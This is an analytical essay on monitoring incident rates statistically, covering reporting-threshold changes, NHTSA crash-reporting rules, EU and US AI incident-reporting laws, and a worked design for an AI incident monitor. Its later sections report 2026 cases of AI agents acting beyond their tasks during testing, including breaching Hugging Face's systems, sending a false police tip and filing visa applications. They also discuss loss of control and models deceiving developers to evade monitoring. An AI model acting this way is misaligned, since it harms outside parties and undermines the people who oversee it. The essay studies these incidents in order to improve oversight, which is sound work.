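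Suppose the captured share rises from 40% to 60% in equal steps over a year. No single week looks unusual. If incidents occur at the limit rate, the regulator's score averages 1.3 after ten weeks, 5 after six months and about 670 after a year, because each bet is slightly better than fair and these small advantages multiply.

The guarantee also fails if someone chooses the threshold after seeing the count. Suppose a service at its limit averages 0.5 clear-cut incidents and 0.25 borderline ones a week. Each week, the staff calculate the payoff with and without the borderline cases, using the correct expected count each time, and keep the higher figure. Either definition gives a fair bet by itself, but the higher payoff averages 1.17 a week, and the product over ten weeks averages 4.9. A regulator that can't decide between two definitions can instead split its money equally between them at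 the start, since the average of two e-processes is an e-process.

### Why counts alone cannot separate harm from reporting

If the counts are the only evidence, no better statistic can explain a rise in reports, as the following argument shows.

1. The expected number of reports in any period depends on the true rate and the captured share only through their product.
2. In the Poisson model, the expected numbers determine the probability of every possible series of counts.
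3. If harm rises by half and the captured share stays at 40%, the product is the same at every moment as if harm stays level and the captured share rises to 60%.
4. Every series of counts is therefore equally probable in both cases, and any alarm rule based on counts goes off equally often in both.

If a rule has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm when only reporting has changed, it therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting a real rise of the same size. Neither more data nor a Bayesian analysis would help, because the counts do not change the prior odds between the two explanations.

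A jump in the week a new rule takes effect is probably due to the rule, but that conclusion relies on knowing the date and on assuming that harm seldom jumps on such dates. This reasoning doesn't help with a gradual drift, or when a company launches a new product in the same week.

The captured share cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much a change in reporting can raise the count. If the old rule captured at least 40% of incidents, the change can multiply the count by at most 2.5, so a threefold rise must include some increase in harm. This works only for large increases, and only if the regulator has good evidence for the 40%.

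Mengesha and colleagues recommend following trends in AI incidents rather than absolute numbers, because a stable reporting bias cancels out. If 40% of incidents reach the database in each of two years, the ratio of the two counts is a fair estimate of the ratio of harms. A change in the reporting rule changes the bias, so a trend that spans the rule change is no more reliable than absolute numbers.

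### Using two definitions at once

The most direct remedy is double coding, in which staff classify the same incidents under both the old and the new definition. If the new definition is wider, the regulator can keep counting only the incidents that meet the old one and leave its e-process unchanged. If the new definition is narrower, companies stop reporting the milder incidents, so the regulator has to reclassify past reports and count only incidents that meet both definitions, both before and after the change.

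If staff cannot keep double-coding every report, they can do so for an overlap period and use the results to estimate the rescaling factor. Suppose 40 of 60 reports under the wider rule also meet the old definition. The estimated factor is 1.5, but its 99% upper bound is almost 2, so the wider rule alone could nearly double the number of reports. A regulator that assumes this upper bound and raises its alarm line to 25, as it did for an uncertain delay, needs 19 reports in ten weeks for an alarm. It would need 16 if it knew the factor exactly, and 17 if it had double-coded 600 reports and found the same proportion.

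Double coding does not help with better detection, because the coders see only the incidents that someone found.

### Severe incidents and comparison services

A regulator can also count only severe incidents, such as deaths, which were reportable under every version of the rule and are hard to overlook. The smaller count slows detection. If a fifth of the reported incidents are severe, the regulator needs about 78 weeks instead of 16 to detect a doubled rate. It will also miss a rise in minor harm that leaves severe harm unchanged.

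Another option is to compare the service with a similar one under the same rule. If the new rule raises both services' reports by half, each service is as likely as before to produce the next report, so the coin-toss test for two groups remains valid. But the rule must change both services' reports by the same factor, which is doubtful if one has mostly mild incidents and the other mostly severe ones.

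### Negative controls and empirical calibration

A negative control is an outcome that the product cannot plausibly cause. If reports of it rise too, the likely reason is a change in reporting or some other bias. Schuemie and colleagues base a correction called empirical calibration on negative controls, and they used 93 of them in their study of the swine flu vaccine.

For each negative control, they estimate the logarithm of the rate ratio between vaccinated people and the comparison group. Without bias, these estimates would scatter around zero by chance alone. They fit a normal distribution to the part of the scatter that chance does not explain, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When they test a new outcome with an estimate b and standard error s, they replace the usual statistic b/s with

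z = (b − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

Suppose the estimated rate has doubled (b = 0.69) and s is 0.3. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.01. If μ and σ are both 0.2, the calibrated p-value is 0.09. More data would reduce s but not σ, so even with unlimited data, the estimated rate ratio would have to exceed 1.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

For repeated testing, Schuemie and colleagues simulate counts with biases drawn from the fitted distribution and use these simulations to choose the critical value of the MaxSPRT. In the comparison with the previous year's rates, the MaxSPRT without calibration still gave false signals for 18.3% of the negative controls, compared with 5.4% with calibration.

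The method assumes that the bias for the outcome under test comes from the same distribution as the biases for the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. The assumption is harder to justify after a rule change, because the change may make one kind of incident reportable and leave others as they were. The controls would have to include many incidents near the new threshold. Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100 controls, far more than most incident monitors could find. With only one or two, a regulator might notice a large change in reporting, but it couldn't estimate σ.

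### One fault, twenty incidents

The rule also has to define what counts as one incident. Suppose a faulty software update injures twenty people. Counting this as twenty incidents multiplies the regulator's score by 2^20, or about a million. A service that has one such fault every 40 weeks on average is exactly at its limit of 0.5 incidents a week, but it has a 22% chance of setting off a false alarm in the first ten weeks. For incidents that come in pairs, the chance was 8.3%.

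Counting faults instead of injuries restores the independence that the Poisson model needs. The limit is then one fault in 40 weeks, and the regulator needs about 310 weeks to detect a doubled rate. Detection takes this long because the data contain little information about the fault rate. Twenty injuries from one fault show how much harm a fault can do, but they are no better evidence of how often faults occur than one injury would be. The regulator can track the harm per fault separately, and it doesn't need a statistical alarm to act on a fault that hurts twenty people.

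Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem in an extreme form. Mengesha and colleagues searched one for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025. But the twelve represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some summarized many conversations. Entries grew sixfold and estimated cases at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure is a usable growth rate for harm.

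### The Standing General Order

In 2025, NHTSA changed both the threshold for reporting a crash and the unit it counts. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes in which automation was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving at least under some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. The table compares the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) with the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash.

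| Type of crash | From May 15, 2023 | From June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to a hospital | Within one day, with an update on day ten | Within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within one day if involved, even without being hit | Within five days if hit |
| Airbag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Tow-away | Within five days | Within five days, for automated driving only |
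| Any other crash, for automated driving only | By the 15th of the next month | By the 15th of the next month, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object |
| Crash that concerns several companies | Each company reports | One company reports, unless another has materially different information |

NHTSA issued the amendment 53 days before it took effect, which gave anyone monitoring crashes time to rescale, but they could not look up the right scaling factor because the old order did not ask whether damage exceeded $1,000. Under the new threshold, reporting also depends on which vehicle hit the other. A $500 scrape is reportable if the automated car hit the other vehicle, but not if the other vehicle hit it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026),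 NHTSA explains that it wanted to filter out many of the crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one.

Such crashes were common. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. In 665 of them, the automated vehicle was not the striking vehicle. They judged 78% of the 736 too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, estimates that both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The new threshold may therefore have removed a large share of reports, but these figures don't measure that share.

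The unit of count also changed. Under the old order, General Motors filed its own report on each crash of its subsidiary Cruise, and a contractor did the same for crashes in Waymo's supervised tests. Companies also filed updates. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 crashes, work they describe as slow and prone to error. A monitor that counted records would have multiplied its score by four for a crash with two reports. It would also have shown a drop in June 2025 even if the damage threshold had stayed the same.

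Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, is more optimistic about removing duplicates. Jang reduced 3,773 filings from before and after the amendment to 2,668 distinct crashes, mostly by using an incident number that NHTSA assigns. The number missed only five pairs of duplicate reports.

### How crash rates were adjusted

Waymo publishes its crash rates per mile alongside estimates for human drivers. Waymo (2025) announced in its September 2025 release notes that it would stop comparing the overall rate of crashes with any damage or injury. It said the old and new figures were not directly comparable, and no data on human drivers select crashes by who hit whom. It kept its comparisons for airbag deployments, injuries of any severity and serious injuries because, it said, all such crashes remain reportable.

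The order's text supports this for airbag deployments and for injuries that need hospital treatment, but not for every minor injury. Suppose another car bumps a Waymo vehicle, causing $500 of damage and giving a passenger a sore neck that doesn't need hospital treatment. If no airbag opens and no vehicle is towed, neither the five-day nor the monthly requirement applies. Unless Waymo reports such crashes anyway, its injury rate since June 2025 is too low, though probably only slightly, because even a light impact can damage the expensive sensors on such cars and push the cost above the $1,000 threshold.

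Airbag deployments are therefore the better series for comparing the periods before and after the amendment, but they are much rarer than minor crashes. Waymo's published rates imply about 180 crashes with injuries, 80 with an airbag deployment and three with serious injuries over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo has 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, a difference large enough to detect with so few crashes. A 20% rise in Waymo's own rate would be much harder to detect.

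Jang shows that tow-aways by automated vehicles are less suitable, even though they were reportable under both versions of the order. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did, although the automated vehicle was usually the stationary one. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. A change in a company's recovery practice can therefore change the number of tow-aways even if the definition and the crashes stay the same.

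Jang's figures also show that this could mislead. In 2021–2024, 29.3% of crashes involved a tow-away, an airbag deployment or an evident injury. The totals imply a share of 49.9% for 2025–2026, which looks like a sharp rise in severity. Excluding tow-aways, the share rose from 12.4% to 13.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The rise from 12.4% to 13.3% is surprisingly small. If the new threshold had removed a third of all reports, all of them minor, and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen to 18.6%. Part of the second period came before the amendment, which would make the rise smaller. If that doesn't explain the difference, either the threshold removed few reports or severe crashes became rarer at the same time. We can't determine which explanation is right from the crash files, but we could from the number of airbag deployments per mile.

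NHTSA does not collect mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash counts under the order are useful for surveillance but cannot support risk comparisons without exposure data. NHTSA takes a similar view in its 2026 notice, which describes the order as an early-warning system. It declines to add mileage because of the burden on companies.

### Recoding old reports, and the limits of comparison

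Teoh and colleagues avoided relying on the reporting threshold by applying their own single definition to every crash. They read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no costly sensors or company name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. As a check, they looked at how often the police had actually been involved, which was in 16% of the crashes they had coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". By this definition, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The same method could make crashes reported before and after the 2025 amendment comparable, but Teoh and colleagues consider it unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

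Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the written crash accounts. It rated 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. Adding or removing irrelevant details changed its rating in about 18% of tests. Of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the model rated 20 as not reportable because the written account never mentioned the airbag. Human coders who relied on the account alone would have missed those deployments too.

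Comparing companies would not have avoided the problem. Teoh and colleagues rated 35% of Cruise's crashes as at least possibly reportable to the police, but only 18% of Waymo's. If NHTSA had raised its threshold to that level while both companies were operating, Cruise's count would have nearly doubled relative to Waymo's without any change on the road. Level 2 vehicles are no better as a comparison group for automated vehicles, because the amendment removed the tow-away criterion for Level 2 vehicles and added the damage threshold for automated ones.

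The reporting rules may change again, since NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. In the 2026 notice, it gives comparability with earlier trends as one reason to keep the 30-second window. If it changes other rules, an overlap period with reporting under both the old and new versions would supply the factor that was missing in 2025. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, reporting another 300 minor crashes under the old rule after June 16 would have taken companies about 600 extra hours, compared with an estimated 19,208 hours a year for the whole scheme.

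## How AI incidents are reported, and how late

Crash reports under the US order have a written threshold, a deadline and a public file. No EU or US scheme for other AI incidents has all three. What a company must report, to whom and how soon depends on where it operates and how powerful its models are.

Mandatory reporting of this kind is recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires it too, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. The table lists the EU and US schemes as of December 2026.

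| Scheme | What it counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authorities |
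| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
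| US federal practices, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Three federal agencies |
| Public incident databases | Alleged harm and, in some, near harm | None | Anyone |

### The European definition

Both European duties use the same definition, in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

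- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition leaves out near misses because it requires harm to have actually happened.

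Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days for reporting. It requires developers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. A regulator therefore has to estimate the maximum delay from experience. Article 73 does set maximum delays, but for a different group of products, high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. The EU is phasing in its rules for these systems. For example, the duty of some users to assess the effect on fundamental rights doesn't apply until December 2, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

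### What the US states count

The three state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They share one definition of a critical safety incident, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out as any of four events:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
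- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

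The states differ mainly in what starts the reporting period. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe one has occurred. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains. New York and Illinois will therefore get reports sooner, but more of them will probably turn out to be mistaken, so a monitor will face less delay but more revision. California and Illinois also say that a developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more. That wording doesn't oblige a developer to withdraw a report that proves wrong, so a false report could stay in the count indefinitely.

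If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That warning need not go to the agency that counts incidents.

California's law requires an incident report to include four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's form has the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither list includes the date the company discovered the incident. The agency can calculate the total delay from incident to report, but it can't tell from the form how much of that time passed before discovery, or whether the company met a deadline that runs from discovery.

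Outsiders will see even less, because California and Illinois exempt the reports from their public-records laws and instead require an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information. Only the agencies could therefore run a weekly monitor. California's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and Illinois's is due by January 1, 2029. If the limit were 0.5 incidents a week, or 26 a year, an annual total of 52 would be clear evidence of a doubled rate, but it could arrive up to a year late and might not show which company was responsible.

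Another provision could lower the state counts for reasons unrelated to safety. California may designate federal rules that a developer can follow instead of the state's own, and Illinois must designate any that meet its conditions. In both states, federal rules can qualify without requiring any report to the state. Developers must declare the switch, so the agency would at least know whose incidents its count no longer included.

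New York adds a financial incentive to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

### Control incidents and near misses

The US federal government's approach uses a much wider definition and imposes no legal duty. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The document uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for such systems.

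In this document, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either its operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because they treat the agent's action as instructed. A count of control incidents would therefore miss most deliberate misuse.

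The document also tells each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leaves a common score to future work. Until one exists, two companies could give the same event different severity scores, and a count of "severe" control incidents across companies would combine different scales. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise lists sharing incident information among the remaining tasks.

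The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. But Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents.

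Several AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details about how they use the agreement. It is meant to spread warnings, and nothing known about it suggests that it produces a count of incidents.

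### The public databases

Public incident databases are the easiest source for a monitor to use because anyone can look at them, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions that three of them use.

The AI Incident Database covers alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on reputable news media and counts only harm that has happened, but it defines harm broadly, including violations of labor and intellectual property rights. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could have caused harm, but only if they become public. Its definition therefore excludes incidents that a company fixes quietly, and the other two databases miss them in practice.

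The number of incidents the databases capture also depends on the effort of volunteers and journalists. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage them. A month of strong competition on the leaderboard could raise the count even if harm did not change. The AI Incident Database also hosts several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Anyone monitoring only severe cases would have to classify many of the entries themselves.

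### Whether the Hugging Face breach counted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta say the Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

The breach may not have been reportable under the EU AI Act, because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably caused neither a breach of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding, and a company could argue that they go beyond the text of the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable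 but that future incidents may not be.

Such disputes are likely because the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted well before the breach. For example, the Act sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property.

The state definition led to a different result. California officials said that the breach did not meet their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the definition to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm, so only the fourth, deception, could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, though that depends on what deception means for a machine. The definition makes an exception for tests designed to provoke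 this behavior, but OpenAI had not designed its test to do so, so the exception arguably does not apply. The hardest condition to satisfy is that the event show a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards. A company often can't know whether an event shows deception or a higher risk until someone has investigated it, and one purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

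The same breach is therefore on file at the AI Office but not included in California's mandatory count. An unclear threshold can cause the same inconsistency within a single scheme. Suppose a service at the limit of 0.5 incidents a week averages 0.25 clear cases and 0.25 borderline ones. A company that reports only the clear cases will file half as many reports as an equally safe competitor that reports both. If its lawyers later become more cautious and have it report the borderline cases too, its reports will double, just as they would under a wider definition.

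California's first annual report may be an extreme case. According to Fischer and Presta, no incident in which an AI agent broke out of its limits had clearly met the state's definition of a critical safety incident by the end of November 2026. If the report shows no critical safety incidents, that will be weak evidence about how often companies lose control of their agents, because the events that alarmed governments in 2026 might not have counted.

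### How long the known cases took

The next table gives the dates that Hoefer, Fischer and Presta, and Arnold and Llerena report for five cases from 2026.

| Case | Known dates | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: false tip to the Philadelphia police | Sent in July, detected in late September, police told in early October | About two months to detection, then one or two weeks |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications on a US government website | Filed in May and August, made public in October | About two to five months from filing to publication |
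| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Government told a month after OpenAI's discovery | One month from discovery |
| Google: breaches of three companies | Public told nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked | Nearly two months |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Made public by Hugging Face on July 16 and by OpenAI on July 21 | Five days between the two statements |

These delays start and end at different events. The one-month delay in the Australian case starts when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the delay from the breach itself was longer unless OpenAI noticed it at once. The two-month delay in the Google case ends when the public heard, which may have been later than when the affected companies did. Only the police case has separate dates for the event, its detection and the report.

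In that case, most of the delay came before detection. The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report the tip, but Anthropic told them within a week or two of finding it. It could have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, even though more than two months had passed since the tip. In the Australian case, by contrast, OpenAI finished its own investigation first, and later apologized and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead. A month's delay would have missed either US state's deadline, had the breach been reportable under them.

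The laws' reporting deadlines start only when a company knows, or has reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so they don't limit how long detection takes. Suppose detection takes eight weeks on average, with exponentially distributed delays, and companies always file at the deadline. After ten weeks of monitoring, a regulator with a 15-day rule would have reports of 29% of the incidents so far. New York's 72-hour rule would raise that share to 40%, while keeping the 15-day rule and halving the average detection time would raise it to 44%.

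Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Harm spread thinly over many users may go unnoticed unless those users complain.

Five cases are far too few to estimate a delay distribution, and because of right truncation, the true delays are probably longer than those observed. Publicity also affects when incidents are reported. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. When companies search their old logs, they can release months of reports at once, which has an effect similar to the switch to an online form in the earlier example.

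The number of incidents in the table depends on how they are counted. There are five if each episode counts once, and 26 if every visa application and every organization breached counts separately. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem in the field. For the regulator's bet on a doubled rate, five incidents multiply the score by 32, and 26 multiply it by 67 million. The European Commission does not seem to have a settled figure either, since Uuk reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents there had been.

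### Tests and deployment have different exposures

At least four of the five cases happened while someone was testing a model. The natural exposure for tests is the number of test runs or the hours that agents spend on them, rather than the number of conversations, tasks or hours of customer use, as it is for deployed products. The risk per run also differs. Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI had switched off safety filters that are active in its public products for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach.

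Adding incidents in tests to incidents in deployment can produce a false alarm or hide a real increase. Suppose a developer at the limit of 0.5 incidents a week has 0.4 in tests and 0.1 in deployment. If it doubles its testing, the total rises to 0.9 a week, or 1.8 times the limit. The bet on a doubled rate will then eventually raise an alarm, although neither a test run nor a customer's task has become more dangerous. If the developer instead halves its testing, incidents in tests fall to 0.2 a week, and incidents in deployment can triple to 0.3 a week without raising the total above 0.5.

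The reporting schemes do not clearly separate the two. The state forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model, but internal use also includes ordinary work, such as employees writing code with an unreleased model. The Google case is hard to classify because an outside lab was running the test. Under the Illinois definition, a developer that gives a model to an outside group mainly for research or evaluation has not deployed it, but the lab's test was not obviously internal use by Google either.

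A monitor therefore needs separate counts for test and deployment incidents, each with its own limit and exposure. The federal practices would mainly supply the test count, because they address organizations that train or test agents. The public databases mostly hold deployment incidents, because harm to users is more likely to reach the news.

### Who publishes usage

Waymo's mileage remains the best public example of exposure data for an AI product, because it covers the same driving as the crash count. Public figures for general-purpose AI are much cruder. For example, Matias and Zhang report that Muse, Meta's system for AI agents, quickly passed four million users after its release in September 2026.

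A single user total like this is a poor basis for an expected incident count. Suppose Muse took five weeks to reach four million users. If the number rose steadily, users accumulated 10 million user-weeks. If nearly all of them joined at the start, they accumulated 20 million. The expected number of incidents would differ by a factor of two, which is as large as the increase the regulator wants to detect. The total also doesn't measure how much each person used the system, or how many tasks an agent carried out unattended.

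No company sees all the use of open models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents could work in unconstrained environments. Download counts are at best a rough measure of exposure, because one copy may run all day while another is never used.

The state incident forms have no field for usage. One for the number of tasks or agent-hours since the last report would be easy to add, and a company could give that number to the agency in confidence. Companies should also report usage for periods without incidents, since a company that reports it only after an incident leaves out the exposure in which nothing went wrong.

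### The case for wider reporting

Most proposals for reform would lower the threshold for reporting. GovAI recommends that mandatory schemes include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on what data developers must keep, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and checks that companies fix what failed. Its evidence comes from 2026, when the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own statements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

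Arnold and Llerena propose that events be reported if they are likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That would cover unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety measures, whether or not they cause harm. They want agencies to have the power to adjust the list, because some events become less informative once people understand them. Anyone monitoring the incident rate would have to rescale the expected count at every adjustment.

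Matias and Zhang argue that open models and independently built agents also urgently need incident reporting, which laws aimed at frontier developers will not provide. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot so that countries and companies could learn from one another's incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Pooled data would also ease the problem of small incident counts if the countries used the same definition of an incident.

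Near misses could also help the regulator detect a rising incident rate sooner. If they are ten times as common as incidents and double when incidents do, the regulator can detect a doubled rate in under two weeks instead of 16. But recorded near misses may not rise in step with incidents, because the count also depends on how diligently companies record them. A firm that improves its logging will seem to get worse. Near misses are most useful for finding weak points. Using them as evidence of a rising rate requires checking how thoroughly each company looks for them.

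### Candid reports as a legal risk

A candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these details help people prevent the next incident, but could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor just as much. Companies that expect their reports to be used against them in court may write less, wait for legal advice, or decide that a borderline event does not qualify. All three responses would damage the data, and the last would lower the incident count without any sign that reports were missing.

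Lawmakers have partly addressed this concern. The Commission says in its template for Article 55 reports that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. California and Illinois exempt reports from public-records requests, but that does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents in a lawsuit. In Illinois, the report also goes directly to the Attorney General.

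GovAI suggests pilot schemes for safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymize and combine some reports. They would also let a company send a simple notice first and the full account once it has dealt with the event. Each of these measures could bring in more reports. But if nobody can link an anonymized report to its developer, a regulator can't match incidents to that developer's usage, remove duplicates or trace a later correction.

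Secrecy also limits who can check the government's conclusions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as a way to trust companies to manage risks while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. It concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. If the public then gets only an annual total, outside researchers can't tell whether an agency overlooked a rise in incidents during the year.

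The detailed account of causes carries the greatest legal risk, but monitoring doesn't require it. Monitoring requires an identifier, the dates when the event occurred, was detected and was reported, a severity category, and whether the event happened in testing or deployment. An agency could require these items quickly for a wide range of events, and require the full account, with stronger legal protection, only for serious ones. Companies would still have some reluctance to report, because the dates alone can embarrass a company that took two months to detect an event.

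## Building a monitor for AI incidents

A company sells an AI assistant that carries out tasks on its users' computers, such as paying bills and reordering medicines. A regulator wants to find out quickly whether the assistant causes serious harm more often than the rules allow. It has the company's reports and a few investigators. It can build a monitor from the methods described so far, provided it writes down every choice before the first week of monitoring.

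### The rules, written down in advance

Mengesha and colleagues suggest defining what to count with a question that has four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. Here the question might be how many of the tasks that customers hand to the assistant each week lead to a death, an injury needing hospital treatment or a loss above $50,000. The company monitors its own tests separately and counts one fault that harms several people as one incident.

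The company reports exposure as the number of tasks each week, including weeks without incidents. Use is steady at five million tasks a week. Mengesha and colleagues rank direct figures like this one above estimates pieced together from partial sources, and rank those estimates above ranges given by experts. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate. A regulator that knew only that use was between five and ten million tasks a week would have to assume ten million when raising an alarm and five million when claiming safety. If the true figure were five million, a service with twice the allowed incident rate would then appear to be exactly at its limit in the alarm calculation.

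The regulator sets the limit at 0.1 incidents per million tasks, or 0.5 a week. This limit depends on how much harm people will accept in return for the service, so the regulator cannot derive it from statistics.

The company could clear its backlog of reports on any day, so the regulator assumes no reporting delay when it raises an alarm. When it makes a claim of safety, it assumes an average delay of twelve weeks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) sets the same standard for any monitor built on an uncertain model. The probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below the chosen level under every process the model allows, even unlikely ones.

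Some reports will be wrong, so the regulator keeps two scores, both using the bet on a doubled rate, 2^N · e^(−Λ). The provisional score counts every report that nobody has withdrawn, and the confirmed score counts only those that investigators have upheld. Investigators rule on each report three weeks after the company files it, so this week's confirmed score is the score from three weeks ago, recalculated without the reports they rejected. If the definition of an incident becomes wider, staff classify new reports under both definitions, and the scores include only those that meet the original definition.

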